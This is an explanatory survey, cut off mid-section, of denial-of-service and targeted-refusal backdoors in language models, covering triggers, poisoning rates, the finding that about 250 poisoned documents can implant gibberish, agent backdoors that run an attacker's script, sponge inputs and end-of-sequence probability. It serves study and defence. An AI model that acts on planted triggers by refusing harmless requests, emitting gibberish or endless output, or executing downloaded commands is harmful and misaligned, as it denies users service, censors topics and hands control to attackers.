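# Denial-of-service and targeted-refusal backdoors in generative language models

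## What a denial-of-service backdoor is

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Many backdoors make a model write something harmful, false or biased. A denial-of-service backdoor instead makes the model useless, slow or costly. A closely related type, the targeted-refusal backdoor, makes the model decline harmless requests.

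A user asks a hypothetical cooking assistant how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and it answers in one sentence that ten minutes is enough. An attacker has planted a backdoor in the assistant during training, with the phrase "copper lantern" as its trigger. Another user, who runs a café called Copper Lantern, mentions the name while asking the same question. A gibberish backdoor makes the assistant return a string of unrelated characters. An endless-output backdoor makes it give the ten-minute answer and then repeat that sentence until an outside limit stops it. A length backdoor makes it give a correct, fluent and complete answer that is two thousand words long, with passages on altitude, shell thickness and the history of the egg timer. A targeted-refusal backdoor makes it say politely that it cannot help with this request. With any of these backdoors, the assistant still answers ten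 minutes when the question does not include the café's name.

A trigger can be subtler than a fixed phrase. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which lie in the form of the input, from semantic ones, which lie in its meaning. With a semantic trigger, any question about a certain company or country might activate the backdoor. An attacker can also split a trigger into several keys, such as one in the instruction and another in the accompanying text, so that the backdoor activates only when all of them appear. Earlier work mostly attacked classifiers, which assign labels to texts, and the backdoor made them choose a wrong label. A backdoor in a model that writes free text can make it fail in many more ways.

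### How a model writes and stops

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The surrounding program picks one, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop, which Xu and Parhi (2025) set out in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, builds the whole answer one token at a time. The probability of an answer is therefore a product. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) gives it in a form equivalent to

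P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so a few words in the prompt can redirect the entire answer. Once the model starts writing nonsense, it computes each new token from text that includes that nonsense.

The loop does not set the answer's length in advance. The program stops when the model emits a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token. If a model gives EOS a probability of one half at the end of each sentence, it will write two sentences on average. If that probability drops to one in a hundred, the average rises to a hundred sentences, with no change in how well the model writes. Endless-output backdoors teach the model not to emit EOS when the trigger is present, so the output stops only when it reaches the output cap, the operator's limit on tokens per request.

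### Training, and how poison enters it

Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers, which teaches it how to respond and when to stop. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better, to make answers like the better one more probable. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), shows how the data changes across these stages, from large amounts of low-quality raw internet text to small sets that people have carefully written or compared.

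Data poisoning means planting examples in any of this data to change how the trained model behaves. To create a backdoor, the attacker plants examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. For the cooking assistant, these are questions that contain "copper lantern", each followed by nonsense. The model still learns to answer properly from the rest of the data, which the attacker leaves alone. It can learn both behaviours because they apply to different inputs, those with the trigger and those without it.

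The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has poisoned. Published rates are hard to compare because studies calculate them over different totals. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, mostly poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, which would be a billion tokens in a trillion-token dataset. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned commercial models on ten examples, one of them poisoned, so the rate was 10% even though the attacker had to write only one text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, report poisoning 2% of the requests for a brief summary. Every document also came with an unpoisoned request for a long summary, so the rate over all the examples was about 1%. When a study gives the number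 of poisoned examples, that number is often a better guide to the attacker's effort than the rate.

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker who plants web pages controls little beyond the words on those pages. Zhang, Rando and colleagues assume that this attacker does not know the model's architecture or how it divides text into tokens, cannot choose the order in which the model trains on the documents, and cannot influence anything the developer does after pretraining. The backdoor therefore has to survive instruction tuning and preference training on clean data, and they found that one that makes the model produce gibberish can. Their experiments also assumed that the attacker did not know the finished model's chat format, so they imitated the formats of five other models instead.

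This position is weak but easy to reach. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite a conservative estimate from earlier research that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English edition by timing edits just before a snapshot later used as training data. NIST notes that when a training set is distributed as a list of web addresses, attackers may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Such attackers clearly need less than the full access to the dataset that Xu and Parhi say attacks through the training data require.

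Fine-tuning data enters training later than pretraining data, so less training follows that could remove the poison. In Li and colleagues' threat model, the contributor controls a small part of the instruction-tuning data, through a public dataset or an outsourced fine-tuning job, and has no access to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training procedure or the deployed system. Zhang, Rando and colleagues accept that attacks at this stage are stronger, but consider them less practical because companies often check and curate their proprietary alignment data by hand. That objection is weaker when the data is public or the customer supplies it. The contributor whom Gao and colleagues describe uploads a complete dataset to a commercial fine-tuning service and then offers the resulting model to other people. This attacker chooses all the fine-tuning data, though not the algorithm,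 and so partly acts as a model publisher.

An attacker who publishes a finished model controls its data, training algorithm and weights, and uploads it to a platform such as Hugging Face for others to download. The attacker can change the training objective, for example to penalise the EOS token whenever the trigger is present, or alter the weights directly without any poisoned text. After the download, the attacker no longer has control, and whoever runs the model sets output caps and filters and may fine-tune it further, although NIST notes that researchers have found backdoors that persist through such fine-tuning. In Gao and colleagues' work, only the publisher uses a hidden trigger, while the data contributor relies on open instructions to repeat a word many times. But data contributors can use hidden triggers too, since Li and colleagues planted them through data alone.

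### How researchers measure success

A backdoor has to work when the trigger is present and leave the model's behaviour unchanged otherwise. Researchers measure the first requirement with the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears. If 93 of 100 questions containing "copper lantern" produce gibberish, the rate is 93%. This rate has to be compared with the result of the same test on an unpoisoned model, because an odd phrase may confuse a clean model too. Length backdoors do not give a yes-or-no result for each input, so Li and colleagues report a ratio of average answer lengths instead, and they run the same phrases through a clean model as a control.

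Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. It matters to the attacker because buyers and developers test models on ordinary questions, and a model that has become worse at those may never reach users. Xu and Parhi add that the trigger and the poisoned data should blend in with normal text and that the attack should carry over to other datasets and models. Li and colleagues also want the output to escape notice, which is impossible for a backdoor designed to produce gibberish. The overlong summary should remain fluent and faithful so that neither the user nor an automatic quality check flags it.

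To count gibberish automatically, researchers use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. The calculation multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the text, takes the inverse, and corrects for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Zhang, Rando and colleagues count an answer as gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100 under a separate, unpoisoned model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each token, so a value of 100 means an average probability of 1%. Four tokens of ordinary prose with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25% would have a perplexity of about 2.8. In a short text, a single very improbable token can raise the perplexity considerably. The threshold works well for random characters, but it would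 not detect a refusal or a long-winded summary, because both are probable English. It can also miss a loop, because the model gives a high probability to a sentence that has already been repeated many times.

### Availability, and what an attacker could want

Computer security traditionally sorts harm under confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and programs are what they should be) and availability (the service is there when people need it). NIST uses the same scheme for AI, but replaces confidentiality with "privacy" and, for generative models, adds a category for enabling misuse. It describes an attack on availability as interference with other people's timely and consistent access to what a system provides. The cooking assistant's failures are mainly availability problems, though they don't fit the scheme perfectly. NIST classifies backdoor poisoning of predictive models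 as an attack on integrity, and tampering with a model does violate its integrity. But a length backdoor leaves the answer correct and only makes it slower and more expensive, while a targeted refusal withdraws the service for just one subject.

Li and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to undermine a model economically. Providers commonly charge about five times as much for an output token as for an input token, so a model that generates too much text runs up its users' bills, and the company that offers it may lose customers. A competitor could want that, while a cruder saboteur might simply want a rival's assistant to break down in public.

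Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest an arguably defensive motive. Many assistants now use retrieval, in which a program fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. A website owner could keep AI systems from using the site's text by placing a trigger on its pages. Any model with the matching backdoor would then write gibberish whenever a program fetched one of those pages. The owner would need to have planted the same trigger in the training data beforehand, and the scheme would also harm the person who asked the question.

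Censorship is the obvious use for a targeted refusal. Someone who wants a subject to go undiscussed needs only an assistant that regularly declines to talk about it, not false statements that readers could check and dispute. This use is inferred from what the mechanism can do, not from anyone's observed behaviour. The other motives are researchers' scenarios too. Gao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues all planted their backdoors themselves, in experiments.

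### Attacks that leave the model unaltered

A model can also produce very long outputs when nobody has tampered with it. Inference-time attacks use crafted inputs against unaltered models, and research on them predates work on denial-of-service backdoors in language models. In *Sponge Examples*, a 2020 preprint revised in 2021, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues observed that security research on machine learning had addressed confidentiality and integrity but neglected availability. They looked for inputs that use as much time and energy as possible without being longer than ordinary ones.

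One of their methods exploits how models split text into tokens. The rare word "Athazagoraphobia" breaks into four tokens under a common English vocabulary. With one wrong letter it breaks into seven, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes can break into 16. More tokens require more computation, and in translation a strange input can also make the output longer. The researchers found such inputs with a genetic algorithm, which mutates a pool of candidates and keeps those that take longest to process, so the attacker only needs to measure processing time. On language models, energy use and delay frequently rose by a factor of 30. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from one millisecond to six seconds.

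Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the attacks that followed in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*. In 2021 and 2022, attacks on translation systems made tiny changes to a sentence to delay the EOS token, so that the output ran towards its maximum length. By 2024 researchers were doing the same to large language models with strings found by optimisation. These strings usually look like nonsense, and a simple perplexity filter on the input can catch them. Ordinary wording had little effect at the time. When Gao and colleagues asked seven models for very long outputs, using 125 different requests, the answers averaged under 2,000 tokens. They concluded that the longest answers in the fine-tuning data limit how much output a plain-language attack can produce at inference time.

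That limit does not hold for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that trigger as much reasoning as possible. They tested the prompts on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The reasoning models produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, and the attack drew six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries. These results are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, who used simple requests rather than prompts found through a long search. Still, an attacker in 2026 no longer needs gibberish or access to the training data to make some models write at extreme length.

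Backdoors and crafted inputs to clean models can produce the same visible result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues classify attacks by their effect. They call it "overthinking" when the excess output stays on the subject and ends normally, and "unbounded drift" when the model falls into loops or fails to reach a stopping point. Length backdoors cause overthinking and endless-output backdoors cause unbounded drift, but crafted inputs also cause both. The operator needs different remedies for backdoors and crafted inputs. Replacing the weights with a clean copy removes a backdoor but does nothing against a crafted prompt. A filter for strange inputs has some chance of catching the crafted strings of 2024, but very little chance of catching a backdoor trigger made of two everyday words.

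Tampering with training also does not create a backdoor unless it adds a trigger. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that interferes with training so that the finished model uses more energy and time on every input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list this attack as a backdoor, but it involves no trigger. The distinction matters in practice because a routine speed test could reveal a model that is slow on every input, but would miss one that is slow only when it meets the trigger.

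### Who sets it off

Someone has to supply the trigger for a backdoor to activate. NIST states that, among attacks on predictive models, only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. This fits an attacker who wants something from the model. Li and colleagues describe an "operational attacker", a user working with the poisoner. Their example is someone who wants help with a chemical weapon and types the phrase that switches off the model's safety training.

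A denial-of-service backdoor directly harms other users only if the trigger appears in their requests. An attacker who types the trigger of a gibberish or refusal backdoor only spoils their own answer, although one who triggers endless or overlong output can also burden the provider, particularly on a flat-fee subscription. The trigger can reach other people's requests in a document that a program retrieves, as in the website owner's scheme. Honest users can also type it themselves because it is a common expression or a subject people ask about, in which case the attacker needs no control over the inputs. However, testers may also accidentally type a trigger that many users type, and a phrase rare enough to escape every test may never reach a victim unless somebody delivers it.

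Li and colleagues eased this trade-off by using an ordinary request for brevity as the trigger. In their poisoned examples, long summaries followed an instruction that began with "Briefly". After training, many synonyms of "briefly" also lengthened the answer. A user who asks such a model for a short summary gets a long one that is accurate and well written, and the natural reaction is to ask again, more firmly, for something brief.

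## Gibberish on a trigger

A gibberish backdoor is crude, but the largest published experiments on poisoned pretraining data used one, mainly because researchers can test for nonsense at any stage of training, even when the model can only continue a text. To test a backdoor that makes a model help with harmful requests, they must wait until the model has learned to refuse them, which happens late in training.

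### Broken answers on unrelated tasks

The first results came from instruction tuning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on 756 tasks, such as summarising a text or writing a title for it. They planted a few poisoned examples in some of these tasks and then tested the models on 119 tasks that were absent from training.

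Their trigger was a name, such as "James Bond". In one version of the poison, the answer to any question containing the name was a random word, and in the other it was the name itself. When the researchers inserted the trigger into test questions, the average score fell by 20.0 points with the first version and by 39.3 with the second. Some of the drop occurred because putting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. An unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points in the same kind of test. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4, slightly above the clean model's 46.2.

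The answers in the poisoned training data repeated the trigger phrase, but the trained models often returned a single character or stopped at once. Their answers to triggered questions averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the clean model. The attack would have worked for someone who wanted a useless assistant, but not for someone who wanted the phrase repeated. Breaking a model seems to require less exact learning than making it produce a specific output, and later experiments support this.

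The number of poisoned tasks mattered as well as the number of poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues spread 756 poisoned examples over different numbers of tasks. When they put all of them into two tasks, scores on unseen tasks fell by 10.6 points, barely more than for the clean model. When they spread them over 36 tasks, scores fell by between 42.9 and 46.0 points in different training runs. The wider spread apparently taught the model to respond to the trigger regardless of the task.

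### Poison in the pretraining text

Zhang, Rando and colleagues moved the poisoning to pretraining. They trained five models, with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Each poisoned document imitated a chat in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with 256 bytes of random characters. The characters were different in every document, so the models could not memorise a particular string and could only learn that nonsense follows the trigger.

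The researchers then turned these models into assistants by training them on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. After this training, they added the trigger to a set of ordinary instructions. With a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the models responded with gibberish to up to 100% of the triggered instructions. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than clean models.

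Zhang, Rando and colleagues used this attack to look for the lowest poisoning rate that still worked, because it was the strongest of the four they tried. A rate of 0.01% had about the same effect as 0.1%. At 0.001%, which is one million tokens in their dataset, the backdoor still clearly survived both stages of later training. They estimate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, the open model whose design they copied, by editing Wikipedia alone.

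A backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests was much less effective. After the same later training, the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers, but they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. The researchers suspect that their models were not capable enough to learn the more complex pattern. As with Wan and colleagues' name trigger, a failed attempt to control the model produced something close to a denial of service.

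The results could not show whether the poisoning rate or the absolute amount of poison mattered. Every model in the experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given rate always meant the same amount of poison. The difference is large for an attacker because developers generally train bigger models on more text. If the rate matters, the attacker's work grows with the dataset.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

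Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to separate the two. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Earlier research had recommended this ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal, as the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

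Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of randomly chosen tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 openings of texts it had not seen, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. After reading samples, they judged that an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size. The attack failed with 100 documents.

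The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest model's data is easy to work out:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

At the 0.1% poisoning rate that Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly used, an attacker would need 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of this length. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion tokens. If success depended on the poisoning rate, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the largest model as 250 had on the smallest.

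The two studies roughly agree on how much poison a gibberish backdoor needs. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the minimum was between 168,000 tokens, which failed, and 420,000, which worked. Zhang, Rando and colleagues report no clear effect at 100,000 tokens but found one at one million. The comparison is loose because the poisoned documents looked different and only Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested finished assistants.

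### How constant the number is

Testing only three document counts gives a coarse measurement of the minimum needed. The true minimum could have been 110 documents for the smallest model and 240 for the largest, and the experiment would still have recorded failure at 100 and success at 250 for both. Results recorded during training give better evidence. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly at random, every model had been trained on about half of them by the halfway point, whatever the size of its dataset. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor took hold after a similar number of poisoned documents in all the models. The agreement was closest in the runs with 500 documents, where the ranges for different models overlapped throughout.

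Another difficulty with the main comparison is that model size and dataset size increased together. A larger model may learn a rare pattern from fewer examples, while the additional clean text may dilute the poison, and these two effects could cancel out. Souly and colleagues accept that size may help the attack in this way. In extra runs with the two smaller models, they varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than the poisoning rate.

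The researchers then tested a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also tried inserting the poison about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and just before the end. With the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the timing did not affect how quickly the model learned the backdoor.

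These experiments also show that 250 is not a universal figure. Models train on batches of examples, with their weights adjusted after each batch. In the timing test, the researchers used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and the backdoor worked well after four of them, or about 4,100 examples at Pythia's batch size of 1,024. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments that include some poison, so extra poisoned examples in the same batch help less. They expect such crowding to be rare in real attacks, since a few hundred documents scattered through an enormous corpus would seldom share a batch.

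Fine-tuning gave similar results for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and success hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the dataset size. Lowering it from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

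For the Llama experiments, the researchers fitted a formula to the attack success rate s, given a dataset of n examples of which b are poisoned:

s = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

With no poison, the exponent is −1 and success is close to zero. As b grows, 0.86^b shrinks towards zero, the factor containing n approaches 1, and success approaches 86%. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate therefore grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. If the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples, so "near-constant" is a fair description. But Souly and colleagues warn that many different formulas would fit their data about equally well, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

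The poisoning rate still matters for damage to a model's general performance. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as the corrupted share of its training data rises, but it does not measure backdoors. In its experiments with random corruption, larger models were more sensitive to the rate, and sensitivity also changed during training. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything would therefore still have to consider what percentage of the training data to corrupt. A hidden backdoor avoids this general damage, and Souly and colleagues found almost no difference between a poisoned Pythia model and the original on standard benchmarks.

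### From pretraining to a finished assistant

Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoors only in pretrained models that had not been turned into assistants, and they write that they have not shown an attack that survives realistic later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found backdoors that persisted, but these required about a million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain. A gibberish backdoor from 250 documents could plausibly persist in a finished assistant, but this inference combines two results from different models.

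Souly and colleagues tested alignment training only on a language-switching backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which was backdoored during fine-tuning, 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, which was backdoored during pretraining, the rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been instruction-tuned.

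This does not reveal much about gibberish. The corrective examples taught nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor could hardly choose them so well. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to write sensible answers, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues' models still produced nonsense after it when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues also trained the poisoned Pythia models on more clean pretraining text, and the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three mixtures to compare, so they did not try to derive a rule.

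In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs when 2% of the examples were poisoned. DPO on clean data then disabled it, and a separate model that scores answer quality gave the same range of scores with and without the trigger. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang, Rando and colleagues survived DPO, but it was planted during pretraining, so the difference could come from the stage of poisoning, the behaviour, or the models.

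In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed pretraining poison through the longest sequence of later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents, which are assistants that can run commands on a user's computer. The later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program checks the results. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

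The best version of this attack, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, used as its trigger a file path containing a particular company's name, which can easily occur in a user's own request. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that such paths call for the command. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure had been 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 91.3% after DPO, so the later stages removed almost none of the backdoor. The backdoor was weak just after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. It became visible only with fine-tuning, so a developer who tests a model before that stage could miss it.

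Other versions were much weaker. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the success rate of the same agent fell to 10.5%. When the poison took the form of sample chats, the rare string's success rate never exceeded 1%, although Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used a similar design to make models write gibberish in response to almost every triggered prompt. In a single training run, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, and the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to make a much larger model write nonsense.

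A small, fixed number of documents may thus be enough to teach a model to produce gibberish but not to perform a precise action. The comparison is indirect because the models, triggers and stages of testing differ, but it fits the earlier failures, in which models that did not learn the intended behaviour broke down instead. Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiments showed that poisoned behaviour survives supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Hu and colleagues wrongly attribute this finding to Souly and colleagues.

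### Larger models and real corpora

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because larger training datasets give attackers more places to insert poison while the amount they need stays about the same. The evidence that larger models are themselves more susceptible is mixed. When Wan and colleagues tested an attack that spoils answers on any task, their 11-billion-parameter model was the most robust, with an average drop of 25.0 points compared with 36.9 for the 770-million-parameter model. But when they used poison to make models judge a name positively, larger models were more vulnerable. Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw no clear effect of size on gibberish. In Hu and colleagues' best attack, success rose with size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Size may matter more when the behaviour is harder to learn, but this is a guess from a few studies with different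 designs.

All of these models are small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was far smaller than the leading mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. It accepts that the results make poisoning more plausible but denies that they prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

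Souly and colleagues also trained on only 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use far more, so the proportion of clean text can be much higher in practice. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) poisoned a family of French and English models under conditions closer to these. The models had 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, at least seven times as much text as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study. Two triggers, each made of three Latin words, switched the output from English to French or German. Both worked on about 90% of test texts in the smallest model and on 98% or more in the two larger ones, even though each poisoned example appeared only once in training.

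This shows that a backdoor can persist despite trillions of clean tokens. Godey and colleagues used 25,600 examples for each trigger and did not vary that number, so the result does not show that 250 documents, about a hundredth as many, would be enough. The behaviour they tested was also language switching rather than gibberish. The study isn't a fully independent replication, because the UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned data.

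An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which Souly and colleagues simply assumed. Developers collect far more pages than they keep, and each filter discards some. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poison posted as comments on web pages and estimated that a given attempt has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. The number of pages an attacker must target is the number of documents wanted divided by this probability:

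250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attack would need between 100,000 and one million pages, allowing for a lower chance of success, and they consider this feasible with automated commenting. That is a much larger operation than "250 documents" suggests. The estimate covers poisoned documents in general, but a quality filter can recognise long runs of random characters more easily than ordinary prose. Zhang, Rando and colleagues concede that a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish in their own poison.

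### Perplexity as a yardstick

Nearly all the evidence on gibberish backdoors in pretrained models depends on perplexity, but the two main studies use it differently. Zhang, Rando and colleagues score each answer with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and count those above 100, which gives an attack success rate. Souly and colleagues report the average increase over 300 prompts, which doesn't show how often the trigger works. Suppose a model's continuations normally have a perplexity of 20. The average rises by 200 if the trigger works every time and raises each continuation to 220, but also if it works only a quarter of the time, raising those continuations to 820 and leaving the rest unchanged.

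The choice of perplexity threshold hardly matters for random text. If each token is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the best a model can do on average is give each token a probability of 1 in 100,000. A long text of this kind will therefore have a perplexity of about 100,000 or higher, so a limit of 50, 100 or 1,000 would catch it. The threshold matters more for partly broken text, and for legitimate text that gets a low probability from the scoring model, such as a list of unusual names.

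Repetition causes the opposite error. Take a string of twelve random tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which has a perplexity of 10,000. Now let a model write the string and then repeat it twenty times. Assume for simplicity that every repeated token has a probability of 99%. The whole text has 252 tokens, of which 240 are repeats:

perplexity = (10,000^12 × (1/0.99)^240)^(1/252) ≈ 1.6

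That is far below ordinary prose, although the text is meaningless from beginning to end.

In Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiments, a model poisoned to comply with harmful requests also produced gibberish when triggered, repeating "More Brash and Claiming about Whether There Is or Can Be So" several times in a row. They do not give a perplexity for this output, but the repeated parts would probably score low. They measured that attack with a safety classifier, which detects harmful content, so the gibberish did not count as a success there either. A model caught in such a loop may also fail to stop, which raises the cost of running it as well as lowering the quality of its output.

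Perplexity is also hard to interpret for very short answers. Many of Wan and colleagues' poisoned answers were a single character, and the perplexity of such an answer depends entirely on the probability the scoring model assigned to that character. If the poisoned model ends its answer immediately, there is no text to score. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers with reference answers, which counts random characters, loops and empty answers as failures. But this method requires tasks with known answers and cannot distinguish gibberish from a fluent mistake.

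## Output that does not stop

An endless-output backdoor changes when a model stops generating text and need not make the text itself worse. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the part of a computation that an attack prolongs from how the attack reaches it. Endless-output attacks prolong generation by increasing the number of tokens, which depends on how likely the model is to emit the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Researchers have lowered that likelihood by poisoning data, changing the training objective, altering single bits in memory, and adding faint noise to a voice recording.

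### Stopping as a probability

Suppose that the probability of EOS is the same at every step, and call it p. An answer of exactly n tokens then needs n − 1 steps without EOS, followed by one with it:

P(length = n) = (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p

If a model has the same probability p of producing the end-of-sequence token (EOS) at every step, its average output length is 1/p tokens. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answers ordinary instructions in about 130 tokens, so p is about 0.008. For an average of 16,384 tokens, which was GPT-4o's output limit in 2024, p would be about 0.00006. An attacker would have to make EOS roughly 126 times less likely at each step to raise the average from 130 tokens to 16,384.

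If a model has probability p of stopping at each token and the operator cuts off output at N tokens, the chance that an answer reaches the cap is (1 − p)^N. With p at 1/16,384 and a cap of 16,384, only 37% of answers reach the cap, and the average is about 10,400 tokens because the others end sooner. To raise the average to the cap, the attacker must make p much smaller. For an even chance that 100 answers all reach the cap, p would have to be about 0.0000004. When the average in an experiment exactly equals the cap, the model has therefore almost entirely lost the ability to stop.

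In a real model, the probability changes from step to step. It is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high at the end of a complete answer. If p₁ is the probability of EOS at the first step, p₂ at the second and so on, the average length under a cap of N is a sum of N terms:

average length = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + …

Each term is the chance that the answer is still running at that step. The places where an answer could naturally end matter most, because the factors everywhere else are already close to 1. An attack that lowers the probability of EOS only in mid-sentence would therefore have almost no effect.

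Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, use a related formula in an inference-time attack on models that listen and reply in speech. They add inaudible noise to a recording and adjust it until the model keeps generating. The attack optimises the expected length of the answer, which changes smoothly with the probabilities, because an optimiser cannot work directly on the actual length, which changes in whole numbers. The formula multiplies each possible length by the chance of stopping exactly there and adds the results, but it omits answers that reach the cap. With their cap of 1,024 tokens and a stopping probability of 0.00001 throughout, it gives an expected length of about five tokens, although almost every answer would run to 1,024. The attack still worked because it also lowered the EOS scores directly.

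### Why repetition continues

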